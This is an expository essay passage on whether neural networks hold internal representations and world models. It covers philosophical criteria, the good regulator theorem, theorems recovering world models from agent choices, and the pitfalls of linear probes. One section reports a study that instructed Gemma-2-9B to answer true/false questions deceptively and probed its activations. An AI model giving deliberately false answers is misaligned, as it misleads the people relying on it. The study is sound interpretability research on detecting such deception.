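Ward (2026) proposes a stricter test for directive states, which specify an outcome to bring about. Under this test, such a state is a representation only if it can contribute to its outcome through different sorts of behaviour. A robot's state for "reach the exit" would pass if it could lead the robot to turn left, climb over a box or push a door open, depending on what was in the way. The governor's arms would fail because they can only move the valve. One can extend the test to states that describe how things are. Suppose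 a network's state for Texas leads to "Austin" when the question is about the capital, and to a person's name when the question is about the governor of Texas. That state is hard to dismiss as a relay, because its effect depends on what else the network is computing.

### Conditions for neural networks

Jacqueline Harding proposed conditions specifically for language-processing networks in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023). They concern the activations *h*(*D*) that a system produces when it performs a task *D*, and some property *Z* of the input, such as which state a city is in:

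- Information: the activations carry information about *Z*.
- Use: the system uses this information to perform the task.
- Misrepresentation: it is possible for the activations to misrepresent *Z*.

The first condition depends on what it means to carry information. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes the philosopher Fred Dretske's strict definition, under which a state carries the information that something is so only if, given the state and suitable background conditions, the probability that it is so is 1. Information in this sense is never false, so a theory that equates representing with carrying information leaves no room for mistakes. Other definitions require only that the state reduce uncertainty, which suits trained networks better because their internal states are seldom perfectly reliable.

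The governor plausibly meets all three conditions. The arm angle carries information about the engine's speed, and the valve mechanism uses it. If someone holds the arms up by hand, the valve closes even though the engine is barely turning. But this is a misrepresentation only if we assume that raised arms stand for a fast engine, rather than for "a fast engine or a hand".

Watt put the arms there to respond to the engine, and that purpose settles the matter. Training can play the same role for a hidden unit, as it did in Poldrack's reply about the panda and the gibbon. If training shaped a unit to track Texas, the unit misrepresents any city outside Texas that activates it.

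*Representation in large language models* (2025) adopts conditions very close to Harding's first two but rejects the third, which concerns misrepresentation. Harding wants correct representation to explain why a system succeeds and misrepresentation to explain why it fails. But according to the paper, a mostly inaccurate representation can still produce reliable success on a particular task. For example, a network that placed every city in the southern United States in Texas would be badly wrong about geography, but this would not hurt its performance on a test that included only Texan cities. This is a good reason not to infer accuracy from success. But dropping the third condition creates a problem, because a state that carries information and has an effect but can't be wrong about anything looks very much like one of Ramsey's relays.

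Ramsey accepted another kind of representation, which works by structural correspondence. A road map represents a region because the distances between points on the map match the distances between places on the ground. A network would have something similar if its activations for Dallas and Houston were closer together than those for Dallas and El Paso, and likewise for other pairs of cities. It would also have to use this match. Distances between cities don't help a network that only names state capitals, so in that network the match could be a by-product of training.

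A single hidden unit that is either on or off has so little structure that it can match very little, so the structural standard mostly applies to whole families of activation patterns. The governor is a difficult case for the standard because its arm angle increases with speed. The range of angles therefore mirrors the range of speeds in a simple way, and the valve relies on this correspondence. Defenders of the standard must either accept that the governor has a representation after all or say how much structure is enough.

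Facchin, in *Predictive processing and anti-representationalism*, argues that even a system that predicts the effects of its own movements may have no representations. He describes a simple robotic "brain" that predicts its sensory input and then moves so as to make some of the predictions come true. He argues that none of its components meets the conditions for representation set by the many philosophers who think such a system must contain a structural representation of its surroundings. On his view, the robot has a practical mastery of how movement changes sensation, for example that things look bigger as one approaches them. If he is right, a system could have a world model, in the sense of information that predicts the effects of actions, without representing the world.

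### Representation as a useful description

All these proposals assume there is a fact about whether a given state is a representation. On the deflationary view, there is no such fact beyond the facts about how the mechanism works, and calling a state a representation is a way of describing the mechanism that may be more or less useful.

The philosopher Rosa Cao defends a version of this view that she calls representational pragmatism. She holds that a mechanism in a brain or neural network has a representational role only if researchers can use some probe to identify the relevant state on different occasions, and can intervene on that state with effects that fit the role they have given it. The second condition excludes gerrymandered candidates, which are patterns that someone could pick out after the fact but that play no part in how the system works. Whether a state qualifies also depends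 on the setting and on what researchers want to explain.

The governor's arms meet both of Cao's conditions for someone who wants to know how the valve keeps pace with the engine. One can measure their angle with a protractor, and lifting them closes the valve just as a faster engine would. Someone who only wants to predict how the speed will vary needs only the equations, so van Gelder and Bechtel need not be contradicting each other. Cao's account also allows researchers to call a hidden unit a representation of Texas if a probe for Texas finds it across many prompts and altering it changes the answers in the expected way. They don't have to ask whether it "really" is one.

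In *Predictions in the eye of the beholder* (2020), Baltieri and two colleagues showed that even the Watt governor can be described as a system that contains a model of the steam engine and acts to reduce its prediction errors. They regarded the model as an observer's description rather than a part of the governor, and valued the framework as a mathematical tool.

If representations are only useful descriptions, it makes little sense to ask whether a mechanism needs them in principle, though an explanation may still need them. Researchers can still ask causal questions, such as whether a network outputs "Sacramento" after they replace one pattern of activations with another. The answer does not depend on whether anyone calls the new pattern a representation of California.

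John Krakauer, a neuroscientist at Johns Hopkins, opposes this loose use of "representation". He reserves the term for what people use in overt, deliberate thought, such as contemplating black holes or imagining Narnia. He argues that most intelligent behaviour does not need representations, and that an arctic fox, for example, can survive without thinking about what ice is. He calls this competence without comprehension. In his view, terms such as "cognitive map" and "internal model" are misleading because they imply that animals have already taken the first step towards abstract thought.

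Krakauer claims that competence does not need representations, but he could still accept that a fox retains something from past experience without calling it a representation. His claim therefore leaves open whether competence needs such internal states. He also says that there is no theory yet of the representations people use when they think, which makes his distinction hard to apply to a language model that can write fluently about black holes.

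## What can be proved about capable agents

Most of the disagreements discussed so far are partly about what "representation" means. Mathematical arguments can avoid some of this dispute by starting from what an agent can do and deducing what it must contain. The simplest of these arguments is about a robot in a corridor.

### A cue at the start of a corridor

Suppose a robot sees a red or green light, then drives down a corridor to a junction, where it must turn left if the light was red and right if it was green. The corridor and the junction look the same in both cases. If the robot always turns correctly, its internal state at the junction must differ depending on which light it saw.

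The proof uses the notation of *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025), which describes an agent by two functions. One, *r*, gives the agent's action for each internal state *x*. The other, *u*, gives its next internal state from the current state and the latest sensor reading. If the robot reached the junction in the same state *x* after either light, it would take the same action *r*(*x*) and be wrong in one of the two cases. The two states must also differ all the way along the corridor, because if they ever became equal, identical sensor readings would keep them equal from then on. With eight lights and eight exits, the robot would need at least eight distinct states, or three bits of memory.

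The argument depends on the junction looking the same after each cue. The robots without memory that solved mazes like this one positioned themselves differently each time, so the junction looked different to them.

The need for memory also depends on the agent not acting at random. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, describes a world with two places that look identical, where the agent must take a different action in each to reach its goal. An agent that always responds the same way to the same view never reaches the goal, but one that acts at random and can keep trying eventually does, without remembering anything. But the robot in the corridor can turn only once, and a random turn is wrong half the time.

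Transformers are a more important exception. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) defines a policy as a mapping from the task and the whole history of observations and actions to the next action. A transformer can work this way. If the light is still in its context (the input it receives at each step) when the robot reaches the junction, attention can retrieve it from the earlier token. The transformer then doesn't have to maintain an internal memory of the light as the robot moves down the corridor, because the context already contains a record of it. If the light has dropped out of the context and the transformer made no note of it, the robot can only guess.

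The argument proves something fairly strong for other agents, since the robot's state at the junction carries information about the light and controls the turn. But that state is not necessarily an intermediate representation. The robot could store the colour of the light, which was its input, or decide as soon as it sees the light and store "turn left", which is its output.

### The good regulator theorem

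In cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals, Conant and Ashby (1970) claimed to prove that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be a model of the system it regulates. Their paper, *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, concluded that the brain, insofar as it keeps its owner alive, must learn by forming models of its environment.

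In Conant and Ashby's set-up, a system is in state *s*, a regulator takes action *r*, and together they determine the outcome *z*. For a heating controller, *s* could be the weather, *r* the heater setting and *z* the indoor temperature. Conant and Ashby call regulation successful if the outcomes vary as little as possible. They measure this variation by the entropy of the outcomes, *H*(*Z*) = −Σ *p*(*z*) log *p*(*z*), which is zero if the outcome is always the same.

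Suppose that in cold weather a controller sometimes chooses "medium" and sometimes "high", and that these settings lead to different temperatures. Choosing one more often and the other less often would make the outcomes more uneven and lower the entropy, so the controller is not optimal. An optimal controller must therefore use only settings that lead to the same temperature in a given kind of weather, and it can drop all but one of them without making the result worse. This leaves a function *h* from the weather to the heater setting. Conant and Ashby count this function as a model.

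The good regulator theorem uses "model" in a very weak sense. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, wrote that he had perhaps never seen a maths paper with a more misleading title and summary. Making a model usually means reconstructing the system's variables, which the proof doesn't require the regulator to do. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, add that *h*, the mapping from the system's states to the regulator's actions, may be constant. If a building were so well insulated that the weather made no difference, a heater stuck on one setting would regulate it perfectly and would count as a model of the weather. Low entropy is also an odd standard of success, since a controller that kept the house at exactly 5 °C all year would meet it.

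Conant and Ashby conceded that some optimal regulators are not models, and said only that these are unnecessarily complex. One example is a heater that alternates at random between two settings with the same effect. *thoughts on the good regulator theorem*, a blog post prompted by Wentworth's, concludes that the theorem is correct but trivial. Writers still use the slogan. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), a critique of the idea that computation suffices for consciousness, accepts because of the theorem that regulation requires an internal model, and counts a thermostat as having one.

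There are better related results. Wentworth argues that a regulator must build an internal model if its information must pass through a narrow enough bottleneck. Control theorists have the internal model principle, which *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) describes as the rigorous statement that fills a similar role. Under suitable conditions, a controller that perfectly cancels some class of disturbances must contain a dynamical copy of what generates them. To cancel a steady 50-hertz hum completely, for example, it must contain something that oscillates at 50 hertz. To cancel a constant disturbance, such as a permanently heavier load on a steam engine, it needs a part that adds up past errors. Watt's governor has no such part, so the engine runs slightly slow under a heavier load. Because the principle covers only perfect cancellation, it doesn't rule out good but imperfect control without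 a model.

Virgo and colleagues prove that if an agent can keep itself or its surroundings within acceptable limits indefinitely, an observer can always describe it as having beliefs about its environment and updating them consistently in response to its sensors. These beliefs are part of the observer's description and may be trivial, so the theorem applies even to the many simple robots that seem to have no model. It therefore cannot show that any particular agent has a substantial model.

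### Recovering a world model from choices

Richens and his colleagues at Google DeepMind set out to prove whether an agent that can reach a wide range of goals must have learned a model of how its environment works, or whether Brooks was right that it can do without one.

The environment has a finite number of states and at least two possible actions. If the agent takes action *a* in state *s*, the next state is *s*′ with a fixed probability *P*. The agent always sees which state it is in, and it can eventually get from any state to any other. In this setting, a world model is an estimate of *P* for every combination of *s*, *a* and *s*′, with a limit on the error.

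Goals consist of sub-goals, each of which requires the agent to reach certain states or take certain actions now, at the next step or eventually. The depth *n* of a goal is the number of sub-goals the agent has to complete in sequence. A goal can also offer alternative sequences, in which case its depth is that of the longest one. Richens and colleagues give the example of a maintenance robot that can either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or go and tell an engineer that the machine is broken.

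An agent is a deterministic policy that takes the history so far and a goal and returns the next action. Its failure rate δ is measured relative to the best possible policy. If the best policy would achieve some goal with probability 0.8, an agent with δ = 0.25 must achieve it with probability at least 0.6. The agent must meet this standard for every goal up to depth *n*. The definition puts no other conditions on the agent, including on its training or internal structure.

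The proof is a method for reading *P* off the agent's choices. Imagine a robot that can kick a jammed door, which opens with probability 0.3 on each kick and then swings shut again. A researcher who doesn't know this probability gives the robot a goal with two alternatives:

- Raise the left arm, then kick the door ten times and have it open at most *k* times.
- Raise the right arm, then kick the door ten times and have it open more than *k* times.

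The robot commits to one alternative by raising an arm. If *k* is 2, the probability of at most two openings is 0.38 and that of more than two is 0.62, so an optimal robot raises its right arm. If *k* is 3, the probabilities are 0.65 and 0.35, so it raises its left. The researcher tries each value of *k* in turn, finds that the robot switches arms at 3, and estimates the probability as 3/10.

A less competent robot might switch in the wrong place, but only within limits. If it raised its left arm when *k* was 1, its probability of success would be at most 0.15, when it could have been 0.85. That alone would put its failure rate above 0.8.

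Each kick takes two sub-goals, one for getting into position and kicking and one for what the door does. Together with raising an arm at the start, ten kicks make a goal of depth 21. More kicks allow a finer estimate. Writing *P̂* for the estimate, Richens and colleagues prove that

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

for any depth *n* greater than 1. If *P* is 0.5 and the agent is optimal, so that δ = 0, the error at depth 51 is at most √(0.5/50) = 0.10. At depth 201 it is at most √(0.5/200) = 0.05, so halving the error takes about four times the depth. The table gives the largest possible error for *P* = 0.5 and some worse agents.

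| Depth *n* | δ = 0 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.32 |
| 201 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| 1,001 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

Even an agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate reveals the probabilities quite accurately if it does so for very deep goals. But the error can still be large relative to the probability of a rare event. For an event with a probability of 0.01, an optimal agent at depth 51 could be off by 0.02, so it could treat the event as impossible.

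Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version of their method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 steps of random exploration. For goals of depth 50, the average error of the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 for the least experienced agents to 0.034 for the most experienced. This is encouraging because the theorem guaranteed nothing about these agents, all of which failed completely at some goals. But the agents were model-based, meaning that they learned explicit estimates of the probabilities and planned with them. The experiment therefore shows that the method can recover a world model from the behaviour of agents that have one, but it is not evidence that agents trained without a model form one.

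### Immediate goals, random choices and hidden states

The theorem does not cover agents that pursue only immediate goals, and Richens and colleagues prove separately that these agents do not need a world model. If every goal is to be in one of certain states after the next action, an optimal agent needs to know only which action is most likely to lead there. It could know that kicking a door works better than pushing it without knowing whether the probabilities of success are 0.9 and 0.8 or 0.2 and 0.1.

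The formal proof uses a world in which all actions have the same effects. Every choice is then optimal whatever the probabilities are, so an agent's choices are compatible with any value of *P* from 0 to 1 and can't be used to estimate it, even roughly. A world model becomes necessary only when the agent has to compare sequences of steps.

Cifuentes extends the main theorem to agents that act partly at random. This matters because many trained agents do so, and because it was conceivable that an agent could use randomness to avoid learning about its environment. It can do so only up to a point. An agent that raised either arm with probability 0.5 would achieve at least half the best possible success rate on every goal of the door-kicking kind, and its choices would reveal nothing. Cifuentes therefore has to assume that δ is below 0.5. If *m* is the number of attempts, so that the depth is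 2*m* + 1, the error is then at most

√( 2*P*(1 − *P*)*L*/*m* ) + 2*L*/(3*m*) + 1/*m*, where *L* = ln( 2(1 − δ)/(1 − 2δ) ).

For *P* = 0.5 and δ = 0, this gives about 0.18 at depth 51 and 0.07 at depth 201, somewhat worse than the 0.10 and 0.05 for agents without randomness.

Cifuentes also drops the assumption that the agent can see which state it is in. Surprisingly, the result holds even if all states look identical and the agent never knows where it is. He explains that the goals in the proof hardly require it to know. Wandering at random is an optimal way to pursue them, because the agent will eventually reach the door and kick it, and there is no penalty for taking a long time. The only decision that requires knowledge is which arm to raise at the start.

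This makes the extension weaker than it sounds. Cifuentes points out that a penalty for delay might make the result false. He also notes that his goals refer to the true states of the world, so an agent may achieve one without being able to tell. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, an agent in a world where everything looks the same would not need to know the probabilities. Because everything depends on the first move, the proof does not show that the agent must remember anything along the way, as the robot in the corridor must.

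Cifuentes also improves on the original proof by simplifying its goals. Those goals have an enormous number of alternatives, because a door can open three times in ten kicks in many different orders. His goals need only two. For example, one alternative could be to kick the door once and have it open, and the other to kick it *s* times and have it stay shut every time. If the door opens with probability 0.3, an optimal agent prefers three failures in a row (0.34) to one success, but prefers one success to four failures (0.24). This switch is enough to show that the probability lies between about 0.28 and 0.32.

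### Whether the model must be active during a run

Richens and colleagues conclude that any sufficiently general agent must encode a world model in its activations, because its policy is a function of those activations. This conclusion does not follow if it means that the activations in any single run encode the model.

For the goals about the door, a robot could use a lookup table with one row for each value of *k*. The rows for 0, 1 and 2 contain "right arm", and the rows from 3 to 10 contain "left arm". The point in the table where the entries change gives a good estimate of the probability that the door opens. But when the robot receives the goal with *k* = 7, it reads only one row and raises its left arm. That choice would be optimal for any probability of the door opening up to about 0.74. The computation in this run therefore needs to carry only the goal and the chosen arm, not the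 probability 0.3.

The theorem concerns an agent's policy, which is how it would respond to every history and goal. The method recovers the transition probabilities *P* by collecting responses to many goals. In a neural network, the weights fix all these responses, so if the network is capable enough, its weights must determine *P*. But each run has to produce only one action. The network might compute that action by predicting what would happen, or its weights might link the goal to the action directly, just as they might link Dallas and "capital" to Austin.

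Richens and colleagues write that their theorem proves the existence of a world model in the agent's policy, "not its specific use", and that they cannot say what the agent knows about its environment. Unlike probing, which reads a network's activations, their method needs only the agent's behaviour, and they present this as an advantage. It is one for an outsider who wants to extract a world model from an agent with secret weights. But a method that never looks at activations cannot distinguish a network that predicts the effects of its actions from a table that gives the same responses.

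One objection is that no real agent could be such a table. A table for all goals would need a row for every combination of goal, current state and progress so far, and Cifuentes shows that the number of goals grows doubly exponentially with depth. Even in a world with two states and two actions, his growth formula gives 2<sup>256</sup> goals at depth 2, a 78-digit number that would require more rows than any computer could store.

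This is a good reply for truly general agents, but it adds an assumption about size that is not part of the theorem. It also gets weaker as the theorem improves, because the less an agent must be able to do before its policy determines a world model, the smaller the table that can do it. In the same small world, restricting goals to two alternatives reduces the formula to 2<sup>16</sup> = 65,536, and Cifuentes uses far fewer goals than that in his proof.

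### Counting facts

The same argument from size applies to recall. Suppose a system must answer questions about 1,000 entities, such as people, cities and countries, and 20 relations between them, such as "was born in" and "is the capital of". If each relation leads from every entity to exactly one other, there are 1,000 × 20 = 20,000 one-step facts. A two-step question starts from an entity and applies two relations in turn, so there are 1,000 × 20 × 20 = 400,000 two-step questions. A system that stores every two-step answer needs 20 times as many entries as one that stores the one-step facts and looks up two in succession. Storing every three-step answer takes 8 million entries, and each further step multiplies that number by 20.

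How much this matters depends on the size of the system. A network as large as gpt-oss-120b, which has 116.8 billion weights, could easily store 400,000 answers. But a million entities and 1,000 relations would give a billion one-step facts and a trillion two-step answers, or more than eight answers for every weight. Real facts are sparser because most relations do not apply to most entities, but storing every combination still soon becomes impractical.

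The number of examples is often a tighter limit than storage. Suppose training covers all 20,000 one-step facts but only 20,000 of the 400,000 two-step questions. A system that only stores the answers it has seen must guess on the other 380,000. A system that answers these correctly must be making some use of the fact that two-step answers follow from one-step facts. This is the main reason to give success on new combinations more weight than success on familiar ones, and it is why experiments on two-step questions try to exclude answers the network could have memorised.

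Economy still does not prove that the system represents the bridge entity. To find which day comes two days after the day after Monday, a system could go from Monday to Tuesday and then to Thursday. It could also add one and two, then count three days on from Monday. The second method is just as economical and works for any starting day and any number of steps. It reaches the answer without working out Tuesday, the intermediate suggested by the question's wording, and uses the number three instead.

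The shortcut works because days follow one another in a regular pattern. In geography, no general rule combines "the state containing" and "the capital of" to give Austin without using the particular facts about Dallas and Texas. For arbitrary facts like these, looking up the bridge entity, here Texas, is the most natural economical method. But a network might exploit any regularities that exist, for example by giving all Texan cities similar embeddings and linking that group to Austin. It would then answer correctly for a Texan city that never appeared in a question about capitals during training, whether or not it had a separate internal representation of Texas.

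## What a probe can and cannot show

Researchers usually start by training a probe to test whether a network that links Texan cities to Austin forms an internal state that represents Texas along the way. Probes take little compute to train and often score very well, but it is easy to read too much into a high score.

### How to train and score a probe

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the residual stream at layer 20 carries information about whether a city is in Texas. She runs the network on several hundred prompts that each mention one American city, and records the activations at the last token of the city's name. She labels each recording 1 if the city is in Texas and 0 if it isn't. The network's own weights stay fixed. She then fits a linear probe, which estimates the probability that the city is in Texas as

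*p* = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−*x*</sup>).

Here *h* is the list of activations, *w* is a list of weights of the same length and *b* is a constant. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results, and σ turns the total into a probability between 0 and 1. Training adjusts *w* and *b* to fit these probabilities to the labels as closely as possible. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for studying the insides of networks, gives the general form *g*(*Wh* + *b*), which also covers probes with many possible answers, such as all 50 states.

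With only two activations per city, training might produce *w* = (2, −1) and *b* = −1. If the activations for Dallas are (2, 1), the total is 4 − 1 − 1 = 2 and the probability of Texas is 0.88. If those for Oakland are (0.5, 2), the total is −2 and the probability is 0.12. The researcher then tests the probe on cities that she left out of training. If El Paso gives (1.5, 0.5), the probability is 0.82, so the probe classifies it correctly. She has to leave out whole cities rather than just some of the prompts about each city, because otherwise the probe could learn that Dallas is in Texas and be tested on Dallas again.

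A probe's accuracy should also be compared with a baseline. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues trained probes on BERT, an early transformer. Their probe for named entities, such as people and places, labelled 93.5% of words correctly, but giving every word the most common label would have scored 86.1%. Their probe for the beginnings of phrases scored only 85.1%, but that was much further above its baseline of 59.3%.

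### When the probe learns the task itself

A probe is also a trained model, so its accuracy may partly reflect what it learned in its own training. Hewitt and Liang (2019) devised a way to measure this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They probed ELMo, an earlier language network, for parts of speech, using 45 tags. For a control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same in every sentence. ELMo could not have learned these tags, so a probe that predicted them must have memorised which word went with which tag. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

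A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored about the same on the real tags (97.3%) but 92.8% on the random ones. Its selectivity was only 4.5 points, so its high accuracy was weak evidence about ELMo. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 points with almost no loss of accuracy.

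Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. The linear probe did slightly better on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but it was more selective on the second. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may just make it easier to tell which word is which.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a method that scored 74.5% on random tags, which would make it the least selective of the methods compared, although another test in the paper indicated the opposite. The paper therefore questions the assumption behind the selectivity measure, that success on random labels must come entirely from the probe.

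A control also has to match the specific shortcut a probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which states from a model's written-out reasoning will lead to success when patched into another run. Early states succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position in the reasoning. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles the labels only among states from the same position. All 50 probes at the layers in the main analysis still did better than this control.

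### When the probe reads something else

Leaving out whole cities prevents simple memorisation, but it doesn't guarantee that the probe detects the right property. If all the cities are in Texas or Maine, a probe might classify every unseen city in those two states correctly just by separating warm places from cold ones. Adding cities in Louisiana, which is also warm, would expose the mistake.

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, show how misleading a probe's accuracy can be. They gave Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model, 250 questions from each of three benchmarks, one each for deduction, induction and inference to the best explanation. At layer 32 of 40, a linear probe identified the intended type of reasoning with 100% accuracy. But each type came from a different benchmark, so a probe that recognised the benchmarks by their wording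 would have scored just as well. Sahoo and colleagues then subtracted from the activations everything they could predict linearly from the benchmark, the number of answer options and the length of the response. The probe's accuracy fell to about 33.5%, barely above the 33.3% expected from guessing.

The paper's conclusion that the separation comes entirely from the format of the questions goes too far. Each type of reasoning has its own benchmark in the data, so subtracting the differences between benchmarks also subtracts any differences between types of reasoning. Accuracy would have fallen to chance even if the network did represent those types. The paper does show that the original 100% accuracy was no evidence either way. Distinguishing the two explanations would take questions of all three types in the same format.

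### When the network does not use the information

Even when a probe reads the right property, what it reads may have no effect on the output. In one condition of *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a linear probe on the final layer recovered the right answer in 73.9% of the trials where the model answered wrongly, 37 times the rate expected from guessing.

In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained small transformers on nested brackets such as ([{}]). Each closing bracket must match the most recent bracket still open, so the researchers knew exactly what the network had to work out. A probe could decode how deeply nested each position was, and in the harder versions of the task its estimates correlated with the true depth at 0.67. Yet removing the directions the probe relied on did not reduce the transformers'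 accuracy.

Accuracy depended on the attention link from each closing bracket to its partner. Blocking that link lowered accuracy on widely separated pairs by 97 percentage points, whereas blocking a random link lowered it by 1.4. But in further experiments, Sharma and colleagues found that the decodable directions help determine where attention goes, so the networks may use depth information at one stage and not need it at another.

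### Amnesic probing

Elazar and colleagues proposed amnesic probing as a way to get from decodability to use. If a network uses a property, then removing the information about it should make the network worse at its task. To remove a probe's direction *w* from the activations *h*, one subtracts the part of *h* that lies along it:

*h*′ = *h* − ((*w* · *h*)/(*w* · *w*)) *w*

In the example above, this moves Dallas from (2, 1) to (0.8, 1.6) and Oakland from (0.5, 2) to (0.9, 1.8). The probe now gives both cities a probability of 0.27, so it no longer distinguishes them. In a real network, a new probe might still detect the property along another direction. Elazar and colleagues therefore trained a new probe after each removal, continuing until no linear probe did noticeably better than the baseline. For comparison, they also removed the same number of random directions.

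They applied this to the activations from which BERT predicts words. Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly.

| Property removed | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Words correct after removal | Words correct after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech (45 tags) | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech (12 tags) | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
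| Beginning of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |

Removing information about parts of speech from BERT's activations did far more damage than removing random directions, so BERT seems to use that information. Information about where phrases begin was easy to decode, but removing it did no harm. Elazar and colleagues also conclude that grammatical roles are important, but the evidence for this is weaker because that test removed 738 directions. BERT has 768 activations per token, so removing any 738 directions destroys nearly everything.

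The result for phrases also depends on the set-up. In the tests in the table, BERT's input included the word it had to predict. When Elazar and colleagues hid that word, as in BERT's training, removing information about where phrases end had a small effect. It lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.3%.

Barez and colleagues point out that unchanged performance after information is removed does not prove that the network wasn't using it, because the network may have a backup, like the program that consulted a second table when its memory slot was blank. Removal may also be incomplete, since linear probes can miss information that a network encodes in other ways, or it may remove correlated properties as well.

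### Features of a probe and features of the model

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) asked which parts of a probe's direction affect a model's behaviour. They gave factual statements to Google's open-weight model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct and instructed it to answer "True" or "False" deceptively. A probe from earlier research could separate the true statements from the false ones almost perfectly.

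They then broke the activations down into features with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that reconstructs each activation vector from a small selection of 16,384 learned directions. They ranked the features once by how closely each feature's direction aligned with the probe's weights, and again by how strongly a small change in the feature affected the model's preference for "True" over "False". Only 12 features were in the top 100 on both rankings, though chance alone would have produced fewer than one.

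Tiwari and colleagues removed groups of features and counted how many answers flipped. Removing 16 shared features, which ranked high on both lists, flipped 13% of the answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. When they ranked the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the shared features had a smaller advantage: removing them flipped 12.2% of the answers, compared with 8.5% for the probe-only features and 1.0% for random ones.

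One might suspect that the shared features were bound to win, because Tiwari and colleagues had selected them partly for their effect on the output. But the features that ranked highest for this effect alone did poorly, as a comparison of sets of equal size shows:

| Removed from the activations | Answers flipped |
|---|---|
| The probe's whole direction | 18.1% |
| 16 features that contribute most to the probe's output | 17.6% |
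| 16 shared features | 12.1% |
| 16 features most aligned with the probe | 6.1% |
| 16 features to which the model's output is most sensitive | 5.4% |
| 16 random features | 0.8% |

The paper's title overstates its findings, as the first row shows. The probe found a direction that the model does use, but the probe's weights alone did not identify the important features, because a feature can align well with the probe but rarely be active. Choosing features by how much they contribute to the probe's output recovered nearly the whole effect. These results come from one model, one layer and one sparse autoencoder, so it is unclear how far they generalise.

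### Why an accurate probe can point the wrong way

Sometimes the whole direction is useless, and Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, explain how this can happen to a probe that decodes very well. They study probes that predict a quantity, such as someone's year of birth. The standard way to fit one is ordinary least squares, which chooses the weights that make the squared errors as small as possible. Ridge regression adds a penalty of λ times the sum of the squared weights. If one describes the activations by directions that vary independently of each other, the weight on each direction is

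*w* = *c*/(*v* + *λ*/*n*),

where *c* is the direction's covariance with the target, *v* is its variance and *n* is the number of examples. Setting λ to zero gives ordinary least squares.

Suppose a linear probe is trained on 8,000 examples and the target has a variance of 1. One useful direction in the activations has a variance of 4 and a covariance of 1 with the target, so its weight is 1/4 = 0.25. Another direction is unrelated to the target and has a variance of only 0.0001. In a sample this size, its covariance with the target will typically be about 0.00011 by chance. Dividing this by its variance gives a weight of 1.1, more than four times that of the useful direction. This barely affects the predictions, because the activations vary so little along the useless direction. But a researcher who pushes the activations along the probe's direction will mostly move them along the useless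 one. With a ridge penalty of λ = 10,000, the useful weight falls only to 0.19, while the useless one falls to about 0.0001.

Emneby and colleagues tested whether Llama-2-7B, a model from 2023, uses the direction that a probe finds. Their prompts gave a person's name followed by "was born in 19", so the next digit is the decade. They replaced the value of one person's activations along the probe's direction with the value from another person. If the model uses that direction, its prediction should move towards the second person's decade. The mean squared error was 13.7 without any intervention and still 13.7 with the direction from ordinary least squares. It fell to 7.1 with the ridge direction and to 6.4 with a direction trained directly on the effects of interventions.

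The Llama probe's error rose from 0.05 to 0.38 on new people, while the ridge probe's hardly changed, so testing on new people would have revealed a problem. But this check does not always work. In a small transformer trained on artificial sequences, the least-squares probe predicted held-out data about ten times better than the ridge probe, but interventions along its direction had almost no effect.

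Ridge regression can't replace interventions either, since Emneby and colleagues used interventions to choose the penalty λ. Too large a penalty made the Llama results worse again, and even the best ridge direction removed only about half of the error. Their theory also applies only to probes for continuous quantities, but most probes, like the one for Texas, sort inputs into classes.

### When a probe finds nothing

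Concluding from a failed probe that the information is absent is just as risky. Suppose a network signals "yes" with the activations (0, 0) or (1, 1), and "no" with (0, 1) or (1, 0). The answer depends on whether the two numbers match, and no weighted sum can separate the two cases. A linear probe would therefore fail, but a probe with a hidden layer could recover the answer.

In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) trained a small transformer to do division modulo 97, with a small non-linear network in place of the usual linear unembedding. The system answered about 95% of new problems correctly, but a linear probe on the same internal states got only about 20% right. In some training runs, the transformer arranged its embeddings in a circle, and the linear probe succeeded too.

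Saurez and colleagues argue that linear probes usually work on ordinary transformers because the unembedding and the part of attention that copies information are linear. Anything these parts read must be available in linear form. But the MLP layers can use information in other forms, so a linear probe might miss an internal state representing Texas if only MLP layers read it.

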